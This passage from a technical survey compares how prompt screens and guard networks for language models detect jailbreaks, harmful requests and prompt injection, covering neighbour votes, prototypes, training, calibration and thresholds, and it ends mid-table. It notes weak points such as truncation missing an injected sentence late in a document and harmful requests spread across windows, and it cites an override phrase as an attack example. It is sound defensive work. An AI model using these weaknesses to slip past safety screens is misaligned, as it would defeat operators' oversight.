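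The votes add almost no computation. Comparing nine vectors of 2,560 numbers with 100 examples takes 2.3 million multiplications, while a model with four billion weights needs roughly four billion for every token. An operator who already runs the language model to answer the user still needs a separate pass to screen the prompt, because the added instruction comes before the prompt and changes all the vectors after it. Without the instruction, one pass could screen the prompt and start the answer.

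### How well kNNGuard works

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard in six domains. Three were topical: requests for code, code outputs and medical prompts, where the screen has to keep an assistant to its subject. The other three concerned security and safety: harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Mindgard, an AI security company, did the research jointly with Lancaster University and published a summary, in which Abdelfattah and colleagues report these averages:

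| Screen | Average F1 | False positive rate plus miss rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard, both branches | 87.4% | 26.3% | about 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 454.6 ms |

The two Nemotron models are fine-tuned guard networks. The middle column is the share of harmless prompts that a screen blocks plus the share of unwanted prompts that it misses. A screen that blocked prompts at random, or blocked all of them, would score 100 per cent.

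F1 averaged 87.4 per cent but differed widely between the topical and security domains. In the topical domains it was 99.1 per cent for code requests, 99.3 for code outputs and 95.3 for medical prompts, with at most 0.9 per cent of on-topic prompts blocked. If the overall figure is a plain average of six domains, the three security domains must average about 76.9 per cent. This is a modest result, because a screen that blocks every prompt gets 66.7 per cent on a balanced test. If the test sets were roughly balanced, the topical domains contributed only a few points of error, and the miss and false-block rates in the security domains must have added up to close to 50 per cent on average, as they would if the screen missed a quarter of attacks and blocked a quarter of harmless prompts.

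The best results come from separating topics, such as coding questions from cooking questions, which is easy for most methods and is a different problem from screening harmful prompts. Abdelfattah and colleagues acknowledge that the security domains were harder. They say that kNNGuard kept the most consistent balance between the two kinds of error there, while other guards did well on one kind and badly on the other.

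The comparison with the Nemotron guards is also uneven because each guard was tested only on the domains relevant to it, and Mindgard warns in its summary that the results are not fully comparable. Safety Guard's 79.2 per cent comes from safety domains alone. If these are the same three domains on which kNNGuard averaged 76.9 per cent, kNNGuard did slightly worse on them, despite its higher overall average. Conversely, kNNGuard's overall average may understate its advantage over Topic Guard. If Topic Guard was tested only on topical domains, its 82.7 per cent should be compared with kNNGuard's topical average of 97.9 per cent. The speed figures depend less on the choice of domains, but vary with prompt length and hardware.

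Ronchetti, working outside the company, measured an AUROC of 0.810 for the full kNNGuard on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.746 on Gemma-4-E4B-it, two open models with about four billion weights. The test used prompts of up to 256 tokens from Aegis 2.0, the collection about harmful subjects. Even with the better model, a random harmful prompt scored lower than a random harmless one in about a fifth of pairs. The activation branch alone scored 0.777 and 0.706, so the embedding vote helped even on short prompts.

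Activations may also depend on a prompt's subject more than their good results suggest. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) compared harmful requests with harmless ones that matched them in surface form, using activations from models of seven to eight billion weights in three families. He concludes that classifiers trained on activations can detect risk but can't judge from context whether a risky-looking request is harmless. Schwarz did not test a neighbour vote, which uses the same kind of vectors but far fewer examples.

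### Prototypes in place of neighbours

An engineer who has chosen activations doesn't have to use a vote. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?*, proposed Latent Prototype Moderation, which summarises each class by its average activation and assigns a new prompt to the nearer average. These averages, the prototypes, are centroids, which do badly with ordinary straight-line distance when a class is widely spread. The method therefore uses Mahalanobis distance:

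D(h, c) = √((h − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m_c))

Here m_c is the average vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how far the vectors spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks differences in directions where prompts vary a lot.

Suppose each prompt's vector has two numbers, with a typical spread of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The harmless average is (0, 0), the harmful average is (3, 3), and a new prompt has the vector (3, 0.5). By straight-line distance, the prompt is 3.04 from the harmless average and 2.5 from the harmful one, so it counts as harmful. Mahalanobis distance divides the differences by 4 and by 1 before combining them. The prompt is then 0.90 from the harmless average and 2.5 from the harmful one, so it counts as harmless. The first number varies so much from prompt to prompt that a difference of 3 is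 weak evidence of the prompt's class.

In later work on the method, Chrabąszcz and colleagues combined the distances from several layers. They fitted a weight for each layer, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that reduces most of them to zero. This adds a small trained head to a method that otherwise needs only averages. The best results came from a sparse selection of layers, mostly middle layers in Mistral and final layers in OLMo2. They measured the effect of each choice by average F1 over several collections of harmful prompts:

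| Model | Straight-line, last layer | Straight-line, several layers | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.17 | 83.73 | 86.25 | 88.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.39 | 80.38 | 84.18 | 87.55 |
| OLMo2 7B | 83.61 | 85.74 | 89.44 | 90.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.97 | 78.96 | 85.36 | 85.95 |

Correcting for spread helped more than adding layers. With every model, Mahalanobis distance on the last layer alone beat straight-line distance on several layers. kNNGuard standardises each position, which is a weaker correction because it ignores how positions vary together.

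Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that their method outperforms the alternatives they tested among models of seven to eight billion weights. Even with a Llama 3 model of one billion weights, it reached an F1 of about 85 and beat the larger guard networks GraniteGuard and ShieldGemma. In a separate check, it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of benign prompts.

They then measured the effect of refusing every prompt that the screen flags, using harmful and harmless prompts from the test split of WildGuardMix. A guard network, WildGuard, judged the answers. With Mistral 7B, the attack success rate fell from 78.3 to 15.9 per cent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9 to 6.2 per cent. With OLMo2 7B, which already refused more without the screen, the attack success rate fell from 20.8 to 14.6 per cent, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The attack success rate was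 still around 15 per cent for every model. New kinds of attack could well succeed more often, because WildGuardMix also supplied training data for the method.

Unlike a neighbour vote, a prototype screen needs to store only one average per class and the covariance matrix, and a few wrong labels hardly move an average over thousands of prompts. But averaging also means that an engineer can't correct one wrongful block by adding one example, and a reviewer can't trace a verdict to particular stored prompts. Mahalanobis distance allows for a class that is more spread out in some directions than others, but like the centroid method, it is still weak when harmful prompts form several separate groups.

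Prototypes probably need more examples too. For vectors of 2,560 numbers, the covariance matrix has almost 3.3 million distinct entries, and the 100 prompts in kNNGuard's bank are too few to estimate them without strong extra assumptions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found their method competitive from about 1,000 examples. They didn't compare it with kNNGuard, and the two methods' published F1 scores come from different tests, so the gap between 90 and 77 per cent doesn't show that prototypes work better than nearest neighbours.

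They traced where the useful information in activations comes from by applying the method to saved copies of OLMo2 7B from different stages of its training. Average F1 rose from 54 to 72 per cent as the model went from one billion to 40 billion tokens of general text. Further training, up to five trillion tokens, added only 6 points, and the instruction tuning that followed added about 10. With models that had no instruction tuning, the method worked on prompts like those in its training data, but its performance dropped more on other collections than it did with tuned models. So although the engineer of an activation screen changes no weights, the screen relies on the developer's earlier training of the model, including examples of what to refuse, and will inherit gaps in that training.

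The vectors can also come from the probabilities that a language model assigns, before it writes anything, to every token that could begin its answer. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) weights the probabilities of selected tokens and scales them to add up to one. The bank holds only harmful prompts. A new prompt's score is its average straight-line distance from its K nearest neighbours in the bank, so a low score marks the prompt as harmful.

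With text embeddings, a bank of this kind blocks many harmless prompts on the same subjects as harmful ones. The paper argues that first-token probabilities avoid this because they cluster tightly for harmful prompts and vary widely for harmless ones. That is plausible for requests the model is inclined to refuse, since refusals tend to begin alike. A jailbreak that makes the model begin a helpful answer might fall outside the cluster. One practical advantage of these probabilities over activations is that scaling puts prompts from different language models into a common space.

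### Long prompts

kNNGuard's bank contains short prompts, but users also paste in reports, emails and long role-plays. Ronchetti tested the screen on inputs of up to 6,459 tokens and found that the activation branch almost stopped working. On harmful content from Aegis 2.0, its average AUROC over the two language models was 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for prompts above 1,000. The embedding vote held up much better, at 0.785 on the long prompts. Combining the branches gave 0.721, which is lower than the embedding vote alone. The activation branch evidently overruled the better branch often enough to do harm.

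Ronchetti attributes the trouble to length drift, truncation and dilution. In length drift, the last token's activation vector combines information from more tokens as a prompt gets longer, and its typical values move away from those of short prompts. The screen standardises the vector with averages from a bank of short prompts, which leaves a large offset unrelated to harm.

To see why this damages the vote, suppose that after standardisation a stored harmful prompt has the vector (0, 1) and a stored harmless one has (0, −1). A short harmful prompt at (0, 1) matches the harmful example exactly and scores almost 1. If length adds 5 to the first number, a long harmful prompt lies at (5, 1). Scaling this vector to unit length gives (0.98, 0.20), which is at cosine distance 0.80 from the harmful example and 1.20 from the harmless one, so the weighted score drops to 0.60. With thousands of numbers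 and noisy neighbours, a difference that small is easily lost.

Ronchetti measured the drift on HaluBench with Qwen3.5-4B. The average vector of supported answers in the short bank had a cosine similarity of 0.840 to the average of new short inputs of the same class. The similarity fell to 0.179 for medium inputs (257 to 1,000 tokens) and 0.255 for longer ones. Drift can't fully explain the screen's errors, because it classified the longest inputs worse than the medium ones even though they were slightly closer to the bank. Part of the shift may also reflect differences in subject and style rather than length, because Ronchetti took the short bank from a single source dataset, while the benchmark combines six.

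The embedding branch's encoder drops everything after the first 256 tokens, so a harmful instruction further down has no effect on the vector. On HaluBench, where the question and answer follow the passage, truncation removed both from every input above 1,000 tokens and from over 60 per cent of the medium-length ones.

Dilution is the loss of information from compressing thousands of tokens into one vector. A single harmful sentence in a long, harmless document may barely change the last token's activation. *Before the Last Token* (2026) gives direct evidence from classifiers trained on activations. A classifier that missed some jailbreaks at the last token detected harm in them, with the same weights, at the tokens of the harmful request. The wording around the request had hidden the harm by the end of the prompt.

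Ronchetti tested three repairs, none of which requires training a model. One, the dual bank, adds a second set of 100 examples, all longer than 512 tokens, with its own averages and layer weights. The screen uses the short bank for prompts of up to 256 tokens and the long bank for anything longer, so results on short prompts don't change. When Ronchetti instead mixed short and long examples in one bank of 100, the combined AUROC on short prompts fell from 0.810 to 0.791 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma.

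The next repair replaces the sentence encoder with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a newer one that accepts up to 32,768 tokens and so encodes the whole prompt. The last repair, window pooling, scores a long prompt at several points. The activation branch uses the vectors at every 256th token, which the model already computes in a single pass. The embedding branch splits the text into overlapping pieces of about 256 tokens and encodes each one. Both branches average the two highest window scores to get the final score. If a prompt's windows score 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the final score is 0.85, whereas an average of all five would be 0.48.

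These are the AUROCs for harmful content in prompts above 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two language models:

| Set-up | Activation vote | Embedding vote | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One mixed bank | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Dual bank | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Dual bank, new encoder | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Dual bank, new encoder, windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

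The repairs raised the activation branch from near chance to 0.828. But the plain embedding vote with long examples in its bank reached 0.894, slightly above the best combined score of 0.886. The difference is well within the uncertainty, as the 95 per cent interval for the combined score runs from 0.855 to 0.914. Running a language model with four billion weights brought no measurable benefit over a small sentence encoder on these prompts. Ronchetti recommends window pooling for long prompts because it gives the best activation scores, but the combined score with all the repairs is 0.853, lower than with the dual bank alone.

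The embedding vote improved from 0.785 to 0.894 although its encoder still used only the first 256 tokens of each prompt, so more text can't explain the gain. The long bank probably helped because its new examples open as long prompts do, with scene-setting or pasted text instead of the direct question typical of short prompts. An engineer may therefore gain more from examples that resemble real traffic than from a more powerful encoder.

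The newer encoder lowered the embedding vote to 0.847, even though it processed the whole prompt. Ronchetti explains that the old encoder compared pieces of equal length, while the new one compared single vectors for documents of very different lengths. But on short prompts, the newer encoder raised the combined AUROC with Gemma from 0.746 to 0.790. Ronchetti tested window pooling only with the new encoder, so it is unknown how well pooled activations would combine with the old encoder's better scores.

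The truncating encoder's good result also depends on where the harmful content was. When Ronchetti scored the first, middle and final pieces of the long Aegis prompts separately, all three were about equally informative, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88. Harmful subject matter ran through the whole prompt, so the opening was enough. But an indirect prompt injection can be a single sentence near the end of an ordinary web page. The encoder would cut that sentence off and produce the same vector with or without the attack, so an operator who screens documents needs to encode the whole text in windows.

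A longer document has more windows and so more chances of two high scores by accident, which means harmless long documents will tend to score higher than harmless short ones and may need a separate threshold. Windows also help little when the verdict depends on two distant parts of a text. On the long HaluBench inputs, the dual bank raised the activation vote from 0.556 to 0.607, but adding windows lowered it to 0.562. In those inputs the answer comes at the end, so the vectors from earlier positions contain no information about it. An attacker could defeat windows in a similar way by spreading a harmful request over a long prompt so that no single piece looks harmful.

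## Training an end-to-end guard network

Training an end-to-end guard changes both the vectors that represent prompts and the rule that classifies them. The engineer writes a taxonomy of harms, labels prompts, adds disguised attacks and harmless prompts that are hard to classify, and fine-tunes a pretrained model on this dataset. Before deployment, the engineer calibrates the guard's scores and tests it on new data.

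### From a taxonomy to training data

A taxonomy lists the kinds of harm that a guard should detect, with guidelines on where each one begins. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses six categories. Its guideline on weapons covers statements that encourage specific crimes or could help someone commit them, so a question about the history of gun laws should pass.

The researchers took the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected and had a Llama model write a response to each. Meta's red team, experts in attacking its models, then labelled the 13,997 pairs. Just over half of the prompts were safe and 3,915 concerned criminal planning, but only 89 concerned self-harm. After they set aside a quarter of the data for testing, about 67 self-harm prompts remained for training. A guard can perform poorly in such a small category and still have a good average score.

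Developers now generate much of this data. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million prompts and responses, some written by people and some by language models. The team chose the labels by a vote among several Qwen models, and these labels scored an F1 above 0.9 against a set of human labels. Voting removes errors that only one model makes, but models from the same family probably share some errors, which the guard will learn.

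Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for prompts on which reasonable policies differ. To find them, the team split its data in half and trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Both guards then labelled the other half, and any prompt they disagreed on was labelled controversial. The Qwen3Guard report is inconsistent about which mixture makes a guard stricter, so anyone copying this method would need to check. The operator decides whether to block controversial prompts.

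Attack variants and difficult harmless prompts need the most care. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how both are produced for a guard with 1.7 billion weights at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company. A language model studies at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak style and derives rules for rewriting ordinary requests in that style. The system applies these rules to both harmful and harmless requests and keeps their labels, so the guard doesn't learn to treat the style itself as harmful. If the new threat is a subject rather than a style, such as help with illegal gambling, every harmless example covers the same subject but makes a legitimate request.

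### How the loss reaches the encoder

In an encoder guard, an encoder with weights θ turns the prompt into a vector h, and a final layer with weights w turns h into a probability of harm, p = σ(w·h). The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The usual loss is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident errors cost the most. Each training step changes both sets of weights to reduce the loss:

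w ← w − η₁(p − y)h  and  θ ← θ − η₂(p − y)Jᵀw

The learning rates η₁ and η₂ set the size of each step, and the matrix J describes how each number in h responds to a small change in each encoder weight. In a stepped design, η₂ is zero, so θ stays frozen. A trained head still receives the first update, but a neighbour vote receives neither, because it has no w to train.

Suppose the harmless cleaning-products question has the vector (1, 0) and the final layer has the weights (2, −1). The raw score w·h is 2 and p is 0.88, so the guard wrongly flags the question with high confidence. With a learning rate of 0.1, updating the final layer alone changes its weights to (1.91, −1) and lowers p to 0.87. If training could also move the vector directly at the same rate, the vector would become (0.82, 0.09) and p would fall to 0.82. In a real network, training moves the vector by changing θ, which also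 moves the vectors of other prompts. A correction can therefore extend to prompts outside the training data, but it can also make correct verdicts wrong.

The final classifier and the encoder often have different learning rates. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) used 0.00005 for the classifier and 0.00002 for the encoder. The classifier starts from random weights and has to change quickly, but large steps could damage the encoder's existing knowledge of language.

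### Encoder guards

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is an example of this form. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, both built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The version with 86 million weights handles several languages, and the one with 22 million is faster but weaker outside English. On an A100 graphics processor, the larger version classifies 512 tokens in 92.4 milliseconds and the smaller in 19.3. Both take only the text as input, not a policy, so an operator who wants a different definition of an attack has to retrain the guard.

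GLiGuard, which Zaratiana and colleagues released in May 2026, has about 300 million weights and takes the policy's labels as input along with the prompt. The input gives the name of each task, such as prompt safety, followed by its possible labels with a special marker before each one, and ends with the prompt. The encoder processes the whole input together, so the vector at each marker reflects its label, the other labels and the prompt. A small network then turns each marker's vector into a score for its label.

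In one pass, GLiGuard can judge whether a prompt is safe, assign it to any of 14 harm categories and identify any of 11 jailbreak strategies. By default, it classifies a prompt as unsafe if either the safety label or a harm category indicates harm. This rule raised the average F1 on five prompt tests to 87.7 per cent, from 87.0 with the safety label alone. On OpenAI's moderation test, however, it lowered F1 from 73.0 to 69.0 per cent because it added false alarms.

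During training, Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the category labels and left some out at random, which prepares the guard for partial lists of categories. An operator can therefore drop categories without retraining. Adding new categories is less certain to work, and the researchers leave tests with other taxonomies to future work.

### Generative guards

A generative guard is a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, which has seven billion parameters, receives an instruction, the policy, the conversation and the required answer format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories. The score is the probability that the first token is "unsafe", so a conversation can score 0.3 even though the written answer would probably be "safe".

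As with an encoder guard, the loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, and training adjusts weights throughout the model to reduce it. To make the guard use the policy, Inan and colleagues removed random categories from the policy during training. In some examples, they removed every category that the prompt violated and changed the label to "safe". The same prompt can therefore have different correct answers under different policies, and the guard can answer correctly under each policy only by using the policy text. An operator can later supply a new policy, with or without a few examples for each category. In a neighbour screen, the prompt's vector usually doesn't depend on the policy, so the operator has to relabel the bank when the policy changes.

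Generative Qwen3Guard follows this design in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights, and covers 119 languages and dialects. It receives the policy and the conversation, and returns one of the three severity labels and a harm category. "Jailbreak" is one of the categories for prompts, so the same guard checks for both harmful subjects and attempts to override instructions.

A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, replaces the written answer with classification layers on top of the language model. For a prompt, these layers use the last token's vector to compute probabilities for the severity labels and harm categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the training as optimising these layers. If the language model stays frozen, this version is a stepped design, because it trains a head on hidden activations.

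| Guard | Weights | Input for screening a prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 7 billion | Policy and conversation | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories |
| Generative Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Policy and conversation | One of three severity labels, with a category |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22 or 86 million | Text only | Score for an attack |
| GLiGuard | About 300 million | Task names, labels and text | Probability for each label |

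Generative guards are usually slower, partly because of their size and partly because of how much text they write. Zaratiana and colleagues timed several guards on an A100 with inputs of 64 tokens. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and the largest Qwen3Guard took 426. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion weights, took only 85 because it writes a single "yes" or "no" instead of a structured answer. An operator who needs only a score can save time by stopping a generative guard once it has produced the verdict.

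### Calibration and testing

A guard's score is calibrated if it matches how often prompts with that score are harmful, so about 80 per cent of prompts that score 0.8 should be harmful. Fine-tuned networks are often overconfident. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw score by a constant T before converting it to a probability. The engineer chooses T using labelled prompts held out from training. With T = 2, a raw score of 4 becomes a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98. Scaling doesn't change the order of the prompts, so AUROC stays the same. The corrected scores stay calibrated only if harmful prompts are about as common in real traffic as in the labelled set.

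Engineers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Zaratiana and colleagues added a term to the loss that favours less extreme probabilities. Chennabasappa and colleagues added one that penalises overconfidence on harmless prompts, as one of several changes in the second version of Prompt Guard. On English prompts, the larger new model caught 97.5 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the old model. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks attacks above harmless prompts overall, hardly changed. The improvement can't be attributed to the new loss alone, because the researchers also changed the training data and narrowed the definition of an attack. Their private test contained only the explicit jailbreak techniques that the new version targets.

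The datasets in that test were not used in training. Inan and colleagues made their own test set by randomly splitting one collection, so its prompts had the same source and labellers as the training prompts. A random split tests whether the guard has learned the policy, but gives little evidence of how it would handle prompts from other sources.

An engineer should also look at individual errors, because test labels can be wrong. Zaratiana and colleagues found a request for a hit man labelled safe in benchmark data, and a greeting labelled unsafe. They conclude that GLiGuard's real error rate is lower than its scores suggest. That is plausible, but they were judging their own guard and checked only prompts where it disagreed with the labels. Some wrong labels must also have matched the guard's mistakes and raised its scores.

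### Intent, negation and context

Joint training can teach the guard to give the user's intent more weight than the prompt's subject, but only if the harmful and harmless training examples can't be separated by subject alone. The Qwen team paired harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. This stops the guard from treating the word "make" as a sign of harm, but it can still separate the two prompts by subject. Ming and colleagues instead kept the subject the same and changed the request, so the guard had to recognise intent.

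Negation poses a similar problem. A question about how to produce toxic fumes and one about how to avoid producing them share most of their words. The networks in these guards can adjust the vector for "fumes" according to other words in the prompt, including "avoid". A general encoder can too, but its original training may give the difference little influence on the final embedding. Safety training can increase that influence because the label depends on the difference. There is little direct evidence of this. GLiGuard correctly passed a question about how to avoid getting involved in illegal gambling, which a benchmark had labelled unsafe, but one example doesn't show that it handles negation reliably.

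Joint training can also teach a guard how an instruction relates to the text around it. A sentence that tells a model to ignore its previous instructions is an attack if someone hides it in an email, but harmless if it is quoted in an article about security. A guard can learn this distinction from examples of both if its input contains enough context. The first Prompt Guard, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), was meant to detect instructions planted in other people's documents as well as direct jailbreaks. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this broader aim caused too many false alarms because the guard had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for, so they limited version 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques.

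Trained guards still rely on surface wording to some extent. GLiGuard flagged a harmless request for marketing help that began with a phrase common in jailbreaks, and it missed some harmful requests inside long fictional stories.

### Data, computation and traceability

kNNGuard needs 100 labelled prompts, while the guards described here needed between thousands and more than a million labelled examples. Language models can reduce the cost of labelling, but someone still has to write the policy and check a sample.

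Training also needs far more memory than running the finished guard. AdamW, a common training method, stores four numbers for each weight (the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages), which takes 16 bytes at four bytes per number. A guard with seven billion weights therefore needs 112 GB before counting intermediate results, more than an 80 GB A100 GPU can hold. Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million weights, needs about 1.4 GB. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on eight A100s. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) reports that WildGuard, another guard with seven billion weights, took around five hours to train on four A100s.

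A trained guard's verdict can't be traced to particular examples, because every training step changes weights used for many prompts. Some guards give a written reason instead. Ming and colleagues train one on another model's explanations so that it returns a justification with each label. The justification may help a reviewer, but it may not match how the guard reached the verdict. *SoK* warns that making a guard more interpretable can also introduce reasoning errors and new ways to attack it.

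### Tuning the encoder first

Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce these demands with a design between the two main types. They trained a small encoder to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, then fitted a separate classifier to its embeddings. The encoder was DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 67 million weights, and each prompt's embedding was the average of its token vectors.

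They trained the encoder on groups of three prompts: an anchor A, a prompt P with the same label and a prompt N with a different one. The basic loss is:

loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + margin)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and the default margin is 1. If the cleaning-products question is the anchor, another harmless question is at distance 0.6 and a request for help with a poisoning is at 0.4, the loss is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.2. Training therefore pulls the harmless pair together and pushes the harmful request away. If the harmless question stays at 0.6, the loss is zero once the harmful request is at least 1.6 from the anchor. The classifier is separate, and its errors are not used to update the encoder.

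The researchers trained guard networks on 8,637 prompts and conversation snippets from the first AEGIS collection and tested them on another 1,037. Replacing the single safe-or-unsafe label with separate labels for each kind of harm raised accuracy from 87.46 to 88.14 per cent, a difference of about seven test examples. After trying many other settings, the researchers reached 88.83 per cent, with an F1 of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.946. Since 61 per cent of the test examples were unsafe, the chance level for AUPRC was about 0.61. The best run held out no training data for validation, so the researchers probably chose it by its test score, which would make that score somewhat optimistic.

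They report that the system matches much larger guards, including a fine-tuned Llama Guard with an F1 of 0.85 and an AUPRC of 0.941. But they copied those scores from the AEGIS paper, which counted ambiguous examples as unsafe, and they removed the examples labelled ambiguous from their own test, which probably made it easier. They also say they tuned on 9,674 examples, which is the size of the training and test sets combined. This may be a slip, but if it is accurate, the encoder had already seen the test data.

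Their timing comparison is doubtful too. They measured about 0.05 seconds for their system and over 140 seconds for the fine-tuned Llama Guard, but Zaratiana and colleagues measured less than half a second for a guard of similar size. The 140-second result is probably due to an unsuitable set-up.

Zheng and colleagues treated safety as topic classification. They avoided encoders trained to detect contradictions, reasoning that contradictory statements usually concern the same topic. This makes sense for sorting prompts by topic, but it doesn't help a screen separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic.

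## Measuring accuracy and setting the threshold

Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A screen with a recall of 95 per cent blocks 950 of these. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so its precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, is only 8.7 per cent. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it blocks only 999 harmless prompts, and precision rises to 48.7 per cent.

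If π is the share of harmful prompts, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = π × r ÷ (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

When harmful prompts are rare, precision depends mostly on how the false positive rate f compares with the share of harmful prompts π. If f is ten times π, the filter blocks at least about ten harmless prompts for every harmful one, even with perfect recall.

Many published tests hide this because about half of their prompts are harmful. The table gives the F1 of three imaginary screens on a balanced test, and what each would do with the million prompts:

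| Recall | False positive rate | F1 on a balanced test | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.969 | 950 | 9,990 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.974 | 950 | 999 |
| 97% | 2% | 0.975 | 970 | 19,980 |

The screen with a false positive rate of 2 per cent has the highest F1. Compared with the screen at 0.1 per cent, it catches 20 more harmful prompts and blocks almost 19,000 more harmless ones.

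### Setting the threshold on held-out traffic

An operator can start with the false positive rate that users will tolerate and work back to a threshold. For example, with a target of 0.1 per cent and 50,000 recent prompts that weren't used to build the screen, the threshold would be the 50th highest score if all the prompts were harmless. But if 0.1 per cent of traffic is harmful, about 50 of these prompts are harmful too, and a good screen gives most of them very high scores. The 50th highest score might then belong to a harmful prompt, and a threshold at that level would miss many attacks. Someone therefore has to label prompts, but only the few hundred with the highest scores, then remove the harmful ones and use the 50th highest score among the rest as the threshold.

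Measuring recall requires a separate set of harmful prompts, because ordinary traffic contains too few. The final test needs prompts that did not influence the rule or the threshold.

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) show how much the threshold can matter. Their guard averages the verdicts of three small networks, with about 47 million weights in total. On 50 test prompts, its F1 rose from 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 to 0.92 at 0.65. They warn that tuning a threshold on the final test set gives results that are too optimistic, and this applies to their own 0.92 because they found the best threshold on those same 50 prompts.

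Fifty prompts are also too few. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to setting the threshold of a prompt screen, recommends using at least 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts to tell a false positive rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent. With 50 harmless prompts, a measured rate of about 3 per cent could mean a true rate anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. Lower rates need far more data. Even if a screen blocks none of 3,000 harmless prompts, it can only be shown, with 95 per cent confidence, to have a false positive rate below about 0.1 per cent.

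Even a calibrated score overstates the risk when harmful prompts are rarer in real traffic than in the calibration data. A score of 0.9 calibrated on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1 that the prompt is harmful. In traffic with one harmful prompt for every 999 harmless ones, the odds drop to 9 to 999, so fewer than 1 in 100 prompts with this score are harmful. If the operator considers one miss as bad as 50 wrongful blocks, blocking is worthwhile once the real probability of harm exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. That corresponds to a threshold of about 0.95 on the balanced scale.

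A new encoder requires a new threshold. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes a screen that blocks any message close enough to a stored example. The screen has no default threshold, because similarity scores from different encoders aren't comparable. The guide uses 0.47 with one of OpenAI's encoders, a value meant only for its own demonstration. Alanova and colleagues used 0.66 with a different encoder. Some encoders give even unrelated prompts a similarity of about 0.7, so with them a threshold of 0.66 would block nearly everything.

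An old threshold will produce a different false positive rate with a new encoder, even though the weighted vote always gives a score between 0 and 1. This is because the new encoder changes which examples are closest and how far away they are. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* recommends first scoring representative text to find a candidate threshold, then running the screen on real traffic in a mode that records scores without blocking anything.

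### Comparing screens at the same false positive rate

Two screens can be compared fairly by setting their thresholds so that both block the same share of the same harmless prompts, and then comparing recall. If one screen catches 90 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, and another catches 80 per cent at 0.5 per cent, it is unclear which is better, because the second might catch 95 per cent with a lower threshold.

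Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared guard networks with trained heads on a language model's activations at matched false positive rates. The heads did better than Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard on indirect injections and attacks on AI agents. Fomin did not test a neighbour vote, and the guards were at a disadvantage because they accept only text and couldn't use the descriptions of the agent's tools.

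Unless two screens are compared at the same false-alarm rate, ranking them is reliable only if one has both higher recall and fewer false alarms. Few published comparisons match false-alarm rates.

### What the direct comparisons found

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, did test a neighbour vote. The two NVIDIA researchers first released the work in 2024. They combined three collections into 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and kept a fifth for testing. For the vote, they counted each stored jailbreak as positive and each harmless prompt as negative, and averaged over the closest 1, 3, 5 or 10. They also fitted random forests and other trained heads on four encoders, and compared two of the forests with PromptGuard, the first version of Meta's small guard network:

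| Screen | Own test set: recall / false positives | ToxicChat: recall / false positives | JailbreakHub: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
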